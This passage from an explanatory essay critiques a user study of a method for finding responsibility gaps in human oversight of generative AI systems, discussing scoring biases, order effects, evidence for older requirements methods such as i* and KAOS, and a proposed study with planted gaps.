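| Quality | What it means | Experts: new method | Experts: plain method | Participants' mean rating | Participants who agreed the new method was better |
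|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The document covers what oversight requires | 3.67 | 3.63 | 4.33 | 23 of 24 |
| Consistency | Its parts do not contradict each other | 4.46 | 3.67 | 4.04 | 22 |
| Process traceability | A reader can follow the reasoning from step to step | 3.71 | 3.79 | 4.08 | 20 |
| Feasibility | The approach is practical to use | 3.96 | 3.75 | 3.63 | 13 |
| Representational traceability | The document links each requirement to the gap, role and pattern behind it | 4.46 | 3.67 | 4.46 | 22 |
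| Conformance | The document follows the expected format and quality standards | 4.58 | 4.21 | 4.17 | 21 |
| Overall | | 3.88 | 3.71 | 4.33 | 21 |

### Tidier, but hardly more complete

The experts saw the largest improvements in consistency and representational traceability, at 0.79 points each. Traceability is useful when a hospital changes the treatment assistant, for example, because clear links help the hospital find the requirements it has to reconsider.

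Completeness is the closest measure of what the furniture shop's managers want to know, because a document that overlooks a gap is incomplete. The new method scored 0.04 points higher on completeness, the same difference as if the experts had given one document in 24 one extra point. A document's links can all be correct even though it leaves something out, as in the worked example for the law firm, where the senior lawyer had no goal.

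Yet 23 of the 24 participants thought the new method was more complete, perhaps because working through a table with a named gap in every cell makes people feel thorough. An analyst's confidence after using the method is therefore poor evidence that the list of gaps is complete.

Participants and experts also disagreed about process traceability, where the experts scored the new method slightly lower. Mao and colleagues suggest three explanations. First, the analyst describes the system and the people separately and combines the results later, which is hard to write up as a single chain of reasoning. Second, the method has more intermediate steps to record. Third, the instructions may not have made it clear enough that participants should write down the links between steps, so some may have reasoned well without recording them. Mao and colleagues plan to try other instructions and templates,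 which would help show whether the fault lies in the method or in the study materials.

The new method took 30.6 minutes on average and the plain method 29.1. Twelve people were slower with the new method, seven were faster and five took the same time. With so few people, the new method could plausibly be anywhere from four minutes faster to seven minutes slower on average. The times look like estimates, since 40 of the 48 are multiples of five. Some participants complained about the learning curve, and one asked for a cheat sheet for each step.

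### Weaknesses in the design

In the procedure Mao and colleagues describe, everyone used the plain method first and the new one second. Only the order of the hospital systems varied, although they write that they varied the order of the tasks to limit learning effects. By the second task, participants had just practised the five moves that the two methods share, which could have improved their documents and hidden some of the extra time that the new steps take. They may also have been tired, which would have had the opposite effect. Neither effect can be separated from that of the method.

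The questionnaire's wording also favoured the new method, because every item asked participants whether they agreed that "Approach 2 is better than Approach 1" in some respect. People tend to agree with statements researchers give them, and these participants could probably guess which approach the researchers had invented. Mao and colleagues tested whether the ratings were statistically above neutral, but that test cannot distinguish a real preference from a habit of agreeing. Wording half the items in favour of the plain method would have helped.

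The experts' scores are better evidence, but they also have problems. The plain method has no patterns or gaps to link, so part of the new method's lead on representational traceability follows from how that measure is defined. The same objection applies to conformance, which partly means following the new method's own format. The experts would also have known which method a writer had used if the document mentioned "autonomous generation" or an "ownership gap".

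Mao and colleagues did not run statistical tests on the differences between the experts' scores. A lead of 0.79 points may well be real, but the overall lead of 0.17 could easily be due to chance. They published the anonymised responses, so others could run those tests.

The most serious weakness is that nobody had a list of the gaps in the two hospital systems. Without one, the experts could judge whether a document looked complete, but they could not count the gaps it had missed or the false alarms.

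Mao and colleagues call their results initial evidence and acknowledge several other limits. Most participants were students, and the two systems, both from healthcare, existed only as short descriptions. The study also had none of the negotiation, deadlines, regulation and office politics that real projects involve.

### Evidence for the older methods

Much of the evidence for the older requirements methods is also weak. Simpson reviewed how researchers had evaluated methods for modelling people and technology together, and found that work on i* relied mainly on case studies, while work on KAOS, the goal-oriented method that van Lamsweerde helped develop, relied mainly on worked examples. The inventors of a method usually carried out the case studies themselves, so a good result might reflect their skill. Ryan and colleagues likewise demonstrated their own version of responsibility modelling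 on two safety-critical AI systems.

Simpson also describes an experiment by Matulevičius and Heymans in which teams of graduate students modeled a problem in either i* or KAOS. Only two teams used each method, and the comparison was inconclusive.

Simpson's own work on a nuclear emergency plan is more informative, because he could compare his findings with later events. He modelled the 2006 plan for accidents at the Hunterston power station in Scotland. His software reported that nobody had the duty to dispose of evacuees' contaminated clothing, or to provide showers and clean clothes. The model showed that the whole response depended on the site's emergency controller declaring an emergency, with no fallback if the accident incapacitated the people who could declare one.

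By 2015 the planners had fixed some of the problems that Simpson found, which suggests that those problems were real. Most of the others remained, including the missing fallback. Observers at two emergency exercises found that communication was the worst problem. Agencies in the same control room could not exchange information electronically and passed messages on carbon paper. The plan described what the agencies had to tell each other but included little about how, so a model built from it could not show these failures in any detail. Neither exercise covered the centres for evacuees, so the observers could not check whether anyone would have provided the showers.

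In another case study, Simpson used official manuals to model the system that warns pilots of an imminent mid-air collision, then showed the model to a pilot and an air traffic controller. Both thought it broadly accurate, but the controller noticed that it was missing a duty. After following the system's instructions, the pilot has to tell air traffic control that the manoeuvre is over.

Simpson cautioned that the experts might have approved the model because it was accurate, or because they understood the notation too poorly to see its mistakes. He suggested deliberately adding flaws to a model and checking whether experts notice them. The same approach could show whether a method finds responsibility gaps.

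### A study that would settle the question

Researchers could write detailed descriptions of several workplaces that use generative AI and plant gaps in each. One description might give nobody the duty to correct a wrong message after it goes out. Another might require a reviewer to compare drafts with instructions that the screen doesn't show. A third might let either of two pharmacists send a letter without the other's agreement. The people who plant the gaps should not have invented any method in the study.

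The descriptions also need to include arrangements that look suspicious but are sound. For example, a paralegal's screen might not show the client's instructions, but she keeps them open in another window, a detail given elsewhere in the description. Without such decoys, an analyst could get a perfect score by reporting everything. In a hypothetical workplace with 20 duties, five of which hide real gaps, an analyst who reported all 20 would find all five.

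| | Gaps reported | Real gaps found | Real gaps missed | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who reports every duty | 20 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Analyst who tests each suspicion | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a project has five real responsibility gaps. An analyst who reports all five mixed in with false ones misses nothing, but the organisation still has to work out which gaps are real. A study should therefore report how many gaps the analyst found, missed and falsely reported.

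Practising analysts should take part, after enough training to use each method properly. They should work on several systems, because a confusing description of a system can matter more than the method. Some of those who modelled a meeting scheduler for Simpson found the scheduler's description harder to understand than the modelling technique. The researchers should vary the order of both the methods and the systems.

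Comparing more than two methods would also help. The plain analysis in Mao and colleagues' study had no separate step for finding gaps, so any benefit of the new steps might come simply from reminding people to look. Researchers could test this by giving one group the plain method plus one instruction to ask who would answer for each bad outcome. If that group found as many gaps as the group with the full table, the table would be unnecessary. Another group could add the realizability test and the decision tree, which should mainly reduce false reports.

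Before scoring, someone should rewrite each reported gap as a plain sentence so that the scorers cannot tell from the vocabulary which method was used. Analysts may also find real gaps that the researchers introduced unintentionally. A separate panel should decide which of these to add to the list, without knowing who reported them.

The study would not need many participants. Suppose each analyst tries two methods, and on average they find 50% of the gaps with one and 65% with the other. If the improvement varies between analysts with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, about 35 analysts would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Mao and colleagues had 24 participants, so their study's size was a smaller problem than its lack of a list of gaps to score against.

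Even so, 35 professionals working for a day or more would cost much more than a questionnaire. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2026), in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, describe a similar dilemma in checking whether organisations comply with human oversight rules. Checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while tests of how well the oversight works take more resources and depend on the context.

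An easier first step would be for an independent panel to list the gaps in the two hospital scenarios and then count how many of them each participant's published answers mention. The panel would have to finish its list before reading any answers. For the follow-up messages, the list would surely include that nobody has to check a message before the patient receives it. The count would replace an impression of completeness, but the problem that everyone used the new method second would remain.

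### Checking a list of gaps in the meantime

An organisation that needs an answer now can have two analysts examine the same system separately and compare their lists. Suppose one finds eight real gaps, the other finds six, and four appear on both lists. The second analyst found half of the first analyst's gaps (four out of eight). If that analyst finds about half of all gaps, the six on the second list suggest a total of about

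8 × 6 / 4 = 12

The two lists contain ten different gaps between them, so about two are probably still missing. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and it is usually too low because both analysts tend to find the obvious gaps and miss the obscure ones. It is most useful as a warning. If the two lists had only one gap in common, the estimated total would rise to 48, and the organisation should not launch the system based on either list.
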